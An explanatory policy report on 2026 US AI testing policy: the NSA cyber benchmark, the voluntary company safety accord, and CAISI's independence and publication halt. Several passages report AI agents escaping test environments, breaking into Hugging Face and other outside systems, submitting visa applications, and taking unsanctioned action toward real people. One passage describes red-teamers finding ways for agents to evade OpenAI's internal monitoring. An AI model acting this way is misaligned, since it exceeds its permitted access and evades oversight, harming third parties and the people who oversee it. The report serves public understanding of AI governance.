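Hammond and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further and move the main responsibility to a civilian agency. Hammond prefers CAISI, which could publish reports and put sensitive findings in a confidential annex. He also worries that foreign customers would trust American models less if they had passed through a spy agency before release. CAISI would still need the NSA's knowledge of real attacks, but the NSA would advise CAISI instead of running the process.

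### What a cyber threshold leaves out

A model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen and still fall below the order's threshold. CAISI could still detect the danger by testing the model under an agreement with the developer, but the order would not provide for early government access or for trusted partners. Early access could be useful in biology too. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could check whether the model helps customers get dangerous sequences past their screening.

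Starting with hacking makes sense because the danger was immediate, hacking tests are easier to grade than biological ones, and defenders can often fix a flaw within days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to produce. Sacks also argued that overseeing every new model would be government overreach and would discourage free speech and innovation. These arguments support a narrow programme, but they do not show that the other dangers are smaller.

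The benchmark is also meant to measure what a model can do, rather than what it will do without being told. A model may be able to break into a company's network but reliably refuse, while a weaker one may try to break in because it has misunderstood its task. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during tests involving an unreleased model. Officials could have learned from a high score on a hacking test that such a model was capable of the attack, but not that it would attack a real company on its own initiative.

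The access period is also tied to a planned release, so it does not cover a developer's earlier internal use of a model or models that the developer never releases. The requirements for protecting a model apply when the government has access, and the order sets no security standard for the developer's own computers before then.

De Mooy adds that dangerous abilities can come from several models working together. One agent might look for flaws, a second might write the attack and a third might decide where to use it, even though each model scores below the threshold when tested alone. She argues that officials should test the combined system, including the tools and data its agents can reach, and hold whoever assembles it responsible. The company that assembles the system may not be the one that trained the models.

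## The September 2026 accord and company self-policing

The access period under Executive Order 14409 comes shortly before a model's release. The incidents that most alarmed Washington in the summer of 2026 happened before that stage, while companies were still running their own tests. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord that leaves it to the companies to prevent and detect such failures.

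### What self-policing means

A company polices itself when it sets its own controls, checks whether they work and corrects its own failures. It may hire an outside auditor, but it chooses the auditor and receives the report. A company can ignore findings from either its auditor or CAISI, but when CAISI does the testing, government officials also know the findings.

Self-policing has practical advantages. A company can monitor a model from the first day of training and shut it down within minutes, whereas CAISI sees only the models a company offers it, and only once the company offers them. But delay costs the company money, so the people who know most about a problem also have a reason to play it down.

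On the day of the signing, Trump described two different arrangements. He told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also predicted that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, companies such as OpenAI and Google would need a way to inspect each other's controls or punish a failure, and the accord's four steps include neither. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

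### The break-ins of summer 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of several such incidents. Meta had reported a testing incident by early August, and Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September, according to Mascellino. In each of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model reached the internet from computers set aside for a test and then accessed someone else's system without permission.

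In these incidents, the developers were running the models themselves, with no malicious user to stop, and the controls around their own tests failed.

The accord also followed warnings from technology leaders that they should slow frontier development or risk losing control of it, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The most prominent of them was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But earlier on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and said the government would not support calls for "guardrails". The accord let him respond to the break-ins without making a new rule.

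### What the companies signed

The accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", although Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump and Amodei signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX.

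The signers begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then set out four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
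2. **An internal checking team.** Its job is to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

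If an unreleased agent escapes from a company's test environment and logs into a stranger's server, the internal controls should have blocked it, or at least detected it. The checking team should find out why the controls failed and have them repaired. The outside auditor should then judge whether the repaired controls would work next time, and the board committee should press the executives if they have done too little. None of these four steps requires anyone to tell the server's owner, the government or the public.

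The steps also leave the most important decision to the company, because they do not define "robust" controls or specify what finding should stop a training run or a release. A company could follow all four steps and still release a model that its auditor thought the company could not control, as long as the company was working on the problem.

The signers added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but they set no date or condition for doing so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the reference vague but noted that it left room for tougher federal rules. Trump signed this statement even though he had called off a signing four months earlier because he disliked regulation.

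### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Courts can enforce constitutions and contracts. The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding".

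House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord more modestly, as a "statement of principles" and voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations". That is probably the most accurate description. A public promise can still affect a company's behaviour, because journalists, customers and investors can ask whether it has hired its auditor. This is easiest when a promise has a visible result and a date, but the accord gave no dates.

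Trump suggested another source of pressure when he said "their companies are at stake" if something went wrong. He also said the authorities would "nab" people who used models for harm, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

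On the day of the signing, Trump said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the FTC chairman, according to Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

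Clayton chairs the group, and his vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist. The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends around 12 February 2027.

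Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. The SI Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The SI Force is therefore considering a wider range of dangers than Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking.

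In the week of that meeting, the leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

Unlike Biden's reporting duty, Michael's system collects reports of things that have already gone wrong. It could fill a gap in the accord, whose four steps do not require companies to tell officials about an incident. But the SI Force has not created a legal duty to report, and the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The leaders' warning still carries some weight because they hold powerful posts in intelligence, defence and consumer protection.

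### Deadlines for December and January

The SI Force's leaders met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published a set of dates that evening. Stan lists five commitments, which correspond to the accord's four steps as follows.

| Step in the accord | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
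| Internal checking team | Form the team | – |
| Outside check | Hire an external auditor | – |
| Board oversight | – | "Aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because by January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

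A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have no definite standards to audit against. The early start could help if the auditor points out weaknesses while the company is still writing the standards, but an auditor that helped write them would later be checking its own work.

Each company is also writing its own standards. One might require staff to investigate within an hour whenever an agent contacts an unknown server, while another might allow a week. Both could pass an audit, but only the first would be likely to catch a break-in in progress. Common standards would solve this, and the companies have promised to work on them at their regular meetings, but the December commitments set no deadline for agreeing on them.

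### How the accord differs from the 2023 commitments

All of the accord's six signers except xAI had already made voluntary safety promises under Biden. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so in July 2023. Nvidia followed that September, as Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) records. Amazon and Microsoft also made such promises in 2023 but did not join the accord.

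| Subject | 2023 commitments | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external testing before each major release | Monitoring during training and deployment; no separate promise to test before release |
| Work of outsiders | Independent experts test the model | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Dangerous uses | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber attacks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as examples |
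| Models acting on their own | Study whether a model can copy itself or control physical systems | Ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking team | None | Yes |
| Board committee | None | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | Spend on cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Not among the four steps |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings between companies on standards |
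| Reports to the public | Reports on significant new models | Not among the four steps |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Encourage people to find and report them | Not among the four steps |
| AI-generated content | Develop labels such as watermarks | Not among the four steps |
| Social harms | Study risks such as discrimination | Not among the four steps |
| Relation to future law | Promises last until regulations on the same issues take effect | Signers say it may make sense to write the steps into law |

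The accord mostly covers how a company organises itself, whereas the 2023 promises were mostly about models and what the public should learn about them. This suits the summer's failures, because a test just before release would not have prevented a break-in months earlier, while monitoring during training might have.

The accord also assigns responsibility more clearly. In 2023 the companies promised outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold them accountable, as AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted. The accord assigns responsibility to an outside auditor and a board committee, though each company chooses both.

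The most serious omission is the promise to publish reports on safety evaluations, which outsiders could read and criticise. The four steps require reports only to people who work for the company or sit on its board. The omission does not necessarily mean that a company has dropped the older promise, since no federal regulations have replaced it.

Rugaber and colleagues reported for the Associated Press that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. A company already taking a step could meet that part of the accord without changing anything.

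### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

The best evidence on how AI companies treat voluntary promises comes from Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They studied the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. They wrote detailed criteria for each of the eight commitments, then gave each company a percentage score based on public evidence that it had met them.

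OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, but the average was a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54% (17 × 16 ÷ 5).

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights, since the details could help thieves. The study therefore shows only that the public could not tell whether eleven companies had kept their promise to protect their weights.

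That finding matters because most of the accord's steps take place inside the companies. Forming a team or hiring an auditor is cheap and easy to announce, so the six companies will probably do both on or close to schedule. Outsiders will find it as hard to tell whether the team has the authority to stop a training run as to tell how secure the model weights are, and most companies disclosed little about weight security.

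The study is a weaker guide to how good the controls will be. Many of the 16 companies do not develop frontier models, and the highest scorer is among the accord's signers. The 2023 promises also had no deadlines like those of December 2026, and no White House group was meeting the companies about them. The break-ins have also given the signers a stronger motive, since a repeat would be expensive and embarrassing. But even a perfect score would not prove that a promise made anyone safer, because a company can carry out a weak promise in full.

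### How independent the auditors can be

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays it, what it can see, and whether it can publish bad news. The signers call for an "independent" auditor but do not define the word. The December commitment is to "hire" one, which suggests that the company will pay. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but American law makes independent directors responsible for appointing a listed company's auditor, and regulators can punish auditors who do poor work. The accord's board committee receives the AI auditor's reports, but the four steps do not make the committee responsible for choosing the auditor.

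On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the six to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Like those examiners, they can see far more than a visitor who tests a finished product. For instance, they could read internal discussions of a failed test and find out who decided to carry on. But a bank examiner works for the government and has a legal right to be there, while METR's staff have access because Anthropic agreed to it.

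OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all study or test AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions and delays are sometimes reasonable. If an assessor finds a sequence of commands that disables OpenAI's monitoring, publishing it immediately would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. OpenAI could fairly ask the assessor to leave the commands out of the report and allow time to fix the fault. OpenAI would find it harder to justify removing the figure for how often the commands worked, or delaying the report until after the model's launch. How much these powers matter therefore depends on how narrowly the companies use them.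 Assessors could help readers judge this by marking each redaction and stating who asked for it.

The agreed scope may be a greater limit, because even an assessor with complete freedom to publish can write only about what it has seen. If OpenAI asks an assessor to examine monitoring but not the security of its test environments, the report could be accurate and still miss the kind of weakness that allowed the Hugging Face break-in.

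METR has in the past declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An assessor that takes no fee has less reason to please the company, but it still needs the company's permission to do its work and could lose access after a harsh report. With METR inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, losing one relationship would not end its work, but the two companies would be relying on the same few experts.

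METR's work at OpenAI shows that an outside check can be both critical and useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor agents inside the company and found several ways an agent could evade it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

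This closely resembled the outside check in the accord, because independent people examined a company's controls and the company improved them. The public also learned about it, which the four steps do not require. An auditor that the same company hires by 31 December could do equally thorough work and report only to the board.

### The signers' defence

The signers argue that safety and rapid development support each other. Huang told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", because companies would develop new ways to make AI safe as well as more capable. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, also thought that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety and security. Detailed rules written in 2026 might require a monitoring method that is obsolete by 2027.

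Johnson also thought the technology had moved too fast for Congress. He said that developments had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier report from the House's own AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". If Congress cannot agree on a law, a voluntary accord at least produces some controls in the meantime. Trump added that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Their complexity is a reason to leave the controls to the developers, but it also makes the job of the accord's outside auditors harder.

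The signers disagreed about how much they had achieved. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu took him to mean that the job was done. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Zuckerberg said it was not "the only thing we will ever do". Amodei warned that the technology had "very real risks" and said the way to address them was "still under discussion".

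The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which gave its defenders an example of restraint. Altman said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. No law required the halt, so it shows that a company can choose safety over speed, but not how often it will do so when it has a lot to lose.

### The critics' objections

Critics also had an example from OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that the company had disregarded internal security warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If so, people at the company saw the problem but lacked the power to make anyone act on it.

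The accord's board committee addresses this most directly, because it lets the checking team and the auditor bypass the executives. It will work only if the directors understand the warnings and are willing to delay a profitable product. A committee that meets a few times a year could also learn of a problem long after the training run has ended.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as the models improved. Other critics objected to the accord's broad language, which makes it hard to prove that a company has broken its commitments. For example, it is much harder to show that a company's controls are not "robust" than to show that it has no auditor.

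Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. He said that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. This challenges Trump's argument that companies will behave because their own survival is at stake. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose OpenAI's test controls, but the agents entered its systems.

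Liability would shift some of those costs back to the developer. The law firm Gerstein Harrow and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. They accuse the company of violating a California computer fraud law and argue that it is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic told prospective investors in September that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. A court could settle some of that uncertainty, and a ruling against OpenAI would give every developer a financial reason to improve its controls, whether or not it had signed the accord.

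## The independence and capacity of the government's testers

AI companies neither choose nor pay the government's testers, so they cannot look for lenient ones, as a company can when it hires its own auditor. But the testers work for politicians, who may have their own reasons to welcome or dislike a result. During 2026 the White House took more control of CAISI, a small centre that lost two leaders between April and July.

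### Three kinds of independence

A tester is independent of the company it tests if the company cannot influence the result, for example by paying the tester, choosing its staff or limiting what it sees. It is independent of political direction if officials cannot dictate its conclusions or fire staff for reaching unwelcome ones. It is free to publish if it can release its findings without permission from the company or the government.

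A tester can be independent in one way but not in others. METR's staff at Anthropic don't answer to politicians, but they work there only because the company lets them. The NSA takes no money from AI companies, but its director answers to the president and its test results are secret. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares AI testing to car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside and sets national standards. A presidential appointee runs that agency, so it is not free of politics either, but it publishes its crash data.

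CAISI is fairly independent of the companies. Most of its money comes from Congress, and no company can dismiss its staff. But it needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, and the developer decides which version to supply. In July, CAISI compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with three American models. It had versions of the American models with their external filters switched off, but they still had the refusals that the companies had trained into them. Only the companies could have supplied versions without those refusals, so the American models' scores may understate what they can do.

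CAISI also has a duty to protect American technology from foreign regulation, which makes it an advocate for the industry it tests. Some members of Congress see a similar conflict in its parent department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. They have discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

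### Money and staff

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about an eighth of the British AI Security Institute's budget. CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology, so it has about $15 million this year. Transformer wrote that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which is consistent with the Associated Press's comparison if the loan is included. Both ratios put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

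The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. Its budget lead is even larger, so it can spend more per employee, which helps because testing uses a lot of computing power. When the two institutes told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, they gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) each, or up to a billion tokens for one test of one model. CAISI also has to run downloaded Chinese models on its own cloud servers. It repeated some of Z.ai's published tests of GLM-5.2 to check that its set-up was not lowering the scores.

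OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, another of its models, each list several weaknesses that British testers found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that the larger British institute gets more done, but does not prove it, because CAISI reports to companies in confidence and a company chooses which findings to mention. Transformer also reports that many people rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. That staff includes CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

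Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in late June, would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, but "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

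OpenAI has also asked policymakers to strengthen CAISI. This request doesn't compromise the centre's independence the way a fee would, because OpenAI cannot attach conditions to money from Congress.

### The change of directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. But Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its dislike of Anthropic.

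Officials could have defended removing Burns as protecting CAISI's independence from companies, since he would have been testing his former employers' models, but the same argument would apply to Christiano, who stayed. Burns had no time to publish a finding, so he was not removed for one. If Transformer's account is right, his removal still showed his successors that the White House could remove a director over its quarrel with a company.

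His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios on 20 July (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), but Representative Ro Khanna later cited reports in a letter that the White House had ousted Fall too.

A Commerce spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). He was still doing both jobs in November. CAISI has therefore gone through the break-ins, the August framework and the September accord without a full-time head.

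### The halt in public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The pause was to last while officials carried out the executive order, and CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

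The reported reason was a growing fear that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That fear is a reason to withhold details of successful jailbreaks, but an overall score is less useful to attackers because they can test any public model themselves. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were helping to carry out Trump's AI policy.

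The halt was only partial. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out on 23 July. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores for named American models, including Mythos Preview, while the text of the Kimi K3 assessment refers to the leading American models only as a group. Officials may have made exceptions for reports about Chinese models, or the rule may have been narrower than the Journal's sources believed.

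CAISI appears never to have published a separate report on an American model under Trump, so the public had less to lose from a halt than it might seem. The June instruction mainly put at risk its reports on Chinese models, which are the most useful to the administration's case against China.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He said CAISI's reports had helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

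Democrats asked broader questions in August. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026) reported that on 4 August a group of senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses frontier models and limits access to them. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He asked for the reasons behind the changes of director, the removal of the web page on testing agreements and the block on reports. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and requested answers by 1 September. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that in October Democrats were still pressing the White House over the August framework.

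No new CAISI assessment of a particular model has become publicly known since July, although the White House finished the framework in early August. Officials could argue that they are still carrying out the order, since companies were complaining in September about missing details.

CAISI still publishes work on methods. NIST's news page lists its draft guidance on measuring uplift and a set of practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing. This guidance can help a company test its own model, but the public can't learn from it which models are dangerous.

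UK AISI is also part of a government, yet it has continued to publish, even about a failure of its own. It reported that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told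 it to stop publishing.

The Associated Press gave a similar account on 8 November, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not name the office, but it probably describes the same change. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal transfer, because officials can give instructions by phone and there may be no order for Congress to request.

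By then the centre had been renamed CAISSI, but the change was mostly in wording. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks for the centre as Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Critics told the Associated Press that closer control could make decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons political, and that officials might change or soften findings to please the technology industry. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a model a week after Trump had praised its developer for signing the September accord, staff who report to the White House would be giving bad news to people with a political interest in the accord's success. They might choose milder words without being told to. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan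 technical experts in such posts.

Supporters of the change argue that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for prominence is strong, because CAISI's distance from the White House had left it with little influence. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department blocked both, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the tested model's capabilities. But according to Transformer, the decision to block them resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's tests made little difference. The test results might have had more influence if CAISI's staff had worked alongside those advisers.

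The promise of money is weaker because Congress sets CAISI's annual funding, and a House committee set the ceiling that held back the June bill. The White House can ask for more or find another loan, but funding has not increased since the move.

CAISI could also gain influence without giving up its freedom to publish. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute still publishes its findings. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a permanent role, which could make it harder for any president to sideline or abolish it. To protect its reports, Congress would probably have to go further and specify when CAISI must publish and who may remove passages.

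### What CAISI and the NSA can each test

CAISI leads the government's unclassified tests. The NSA helps run the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 and decides which models are covered. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Their work overlaps somewhat because both measure hacking ability, but each can do things the other cannot.

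| Question about a model | Better placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would it speed up the methods foreign spies use? | NSA | It studies those methods and can build secret tests around them |
| Can it exploit known flaws in common software? | CAISI | It can use public tests, so outsiders can repeat them on released models |
| Could it help with biological or chemical weapons? | CAISI | The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking |
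| How easily can attackers get past its safeguards or hijack it? | CAISI | It has tested several companies' products for this |
| How far ahead of Chinese models is it? | CAISI for released models | The NSA may know more about unreleased ones |

Suppose the NSA knows of a flaw in a widely used router that the manufacturer has not yet discovered. The agency could test whether a model can make new discoveries by asking it to find the flaw, since the model could not have read the answer online. CAISI could not put that question in a public benchmark. But researchers can rerun CAISI's public tests and point out mistakes, which they cannot do with the NSA's.

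The two also work together. NSA experts helped test OpenAI's o1, for example, and Budd wanted that cooperation to continue. He argued that the NSA is best at dealing with foreign governments that steal or sabotage AI, while CAISI helps companies and outside researchers understand new models. The benchmark's other partners may find it harder to contribute. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

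### How to recognise an altered or suppressed finding

Officials could interfere with a finding in several ways, and the evidence would differ:

- If they changed a score or a conclusion, the published version would differ from an earlier draft or from the test records, with no technical reason for the change.
- If they held back a finished report, a copy of it might emerge, or a message refusing to release it.
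- If they told testers to avoid a subject, it would disappear from later reports, and there might be an instruction explaining why.

A tester's sworn account could support any of these.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. The published reports contain small oddities, but these could have innocent explanations. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. Chance or a change in the set-up could account for the difference, and officials had no obvious reason to make a Chinese model look better. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it at least nine days after that date. The edit could have been part of a political review, but it could just as easily have been a routine update.

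The evidence of suppression is stronger, because the reported June instruction was a decision to keep a whole category of findings from the public, whatever its motive. But no one has publicly identified a finished report that officials blocked.

Khanna's complaint about censorship tests is harder to judge. In reports published in September and December 2025, CAISI measured how closely Chinese models followed Communist Party positions. The AI Action Plan had told it to publish such results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject. CAISI may have run the tests and withheld the results, or it may have used its limited staff time on cyber attacks and safeguards. The Kimi K3 assessment also omits the subject, but it was a preliminary study of cyber abilities only.

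Joint testing gives some protection against tampering. British testers took part in the Kimi K3 assessment and might have objected if American officials had quietly changed its results. CAISI's confidential tests of American models have no comparable public check unless the company or another tester publishes its own results.

Internal documents could settle some of these questions, but they are hard to obtain. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the August framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The request concerned the framework, not CAISI's reports. But Cairncross runs the cyber office, so its files would be an obvious place to look for the June instruction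 and the reasons for it.

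## Voluntary and compulsory testing

Testing is legally voluntary. CAISI and the NSA can test an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees, and no federal law penalises refusal. But the government also buys AI, controls exports and investigates companies, so a developer has to consider how officials might react if it refuses.

### What a refusal costs

How voluntary a test is depends on what happens to a company that turns it down. There are four possibilities:

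- Nothing happens, and the company releases its model as planned.
- The company misses a benefit of taking part, such as the testers' expertise.
- Officials respond with a power they hold for another purpose, for example by ending a contract.
- The law imposes a penalty, such as a fine or a ban on release.

Testing is voluntary if a company that refuses loses only the benefits of testing, but not if it faces a fine. If officials might respond to a refusal by using an unrelated power, the test is voluntary on paper but the company is under pressure to agree. Recognising this pressure requires asking whether officials would have taken the same step if the company had agreed. An agency that drops a model because it costs too much is not punishing a refusal, even if the company turned down a test the week before. Officials' motives are hard to prove, and a company may give in before anyone has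 threatened it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray expected that developers would gradually come under pressure to accept testing under Executive Order 14409. It wrote that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care", meaning the conduct that a court expects of a careful company. If a developer that had not let the government test its model were sued over an attack that used the model, the plaintiff's lawyers could point out that its rivals had accepted testing. The developer might lose the case even though it had broken no law on testing.

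### Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409

Trump addressed the fear of compulsory approval in section 3(c) of the order. According to the Federal Register, nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Preclearance means official permission before a release. The clause limits only what "this section" authorises.

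It applies only to section 3, which covers the cyber benchmark and the access framework. Under section 5, nothing in the order impairs the legal authority of any department or agency. The Commerce Department therefore keeps its power over exports, and the president could still use the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies.

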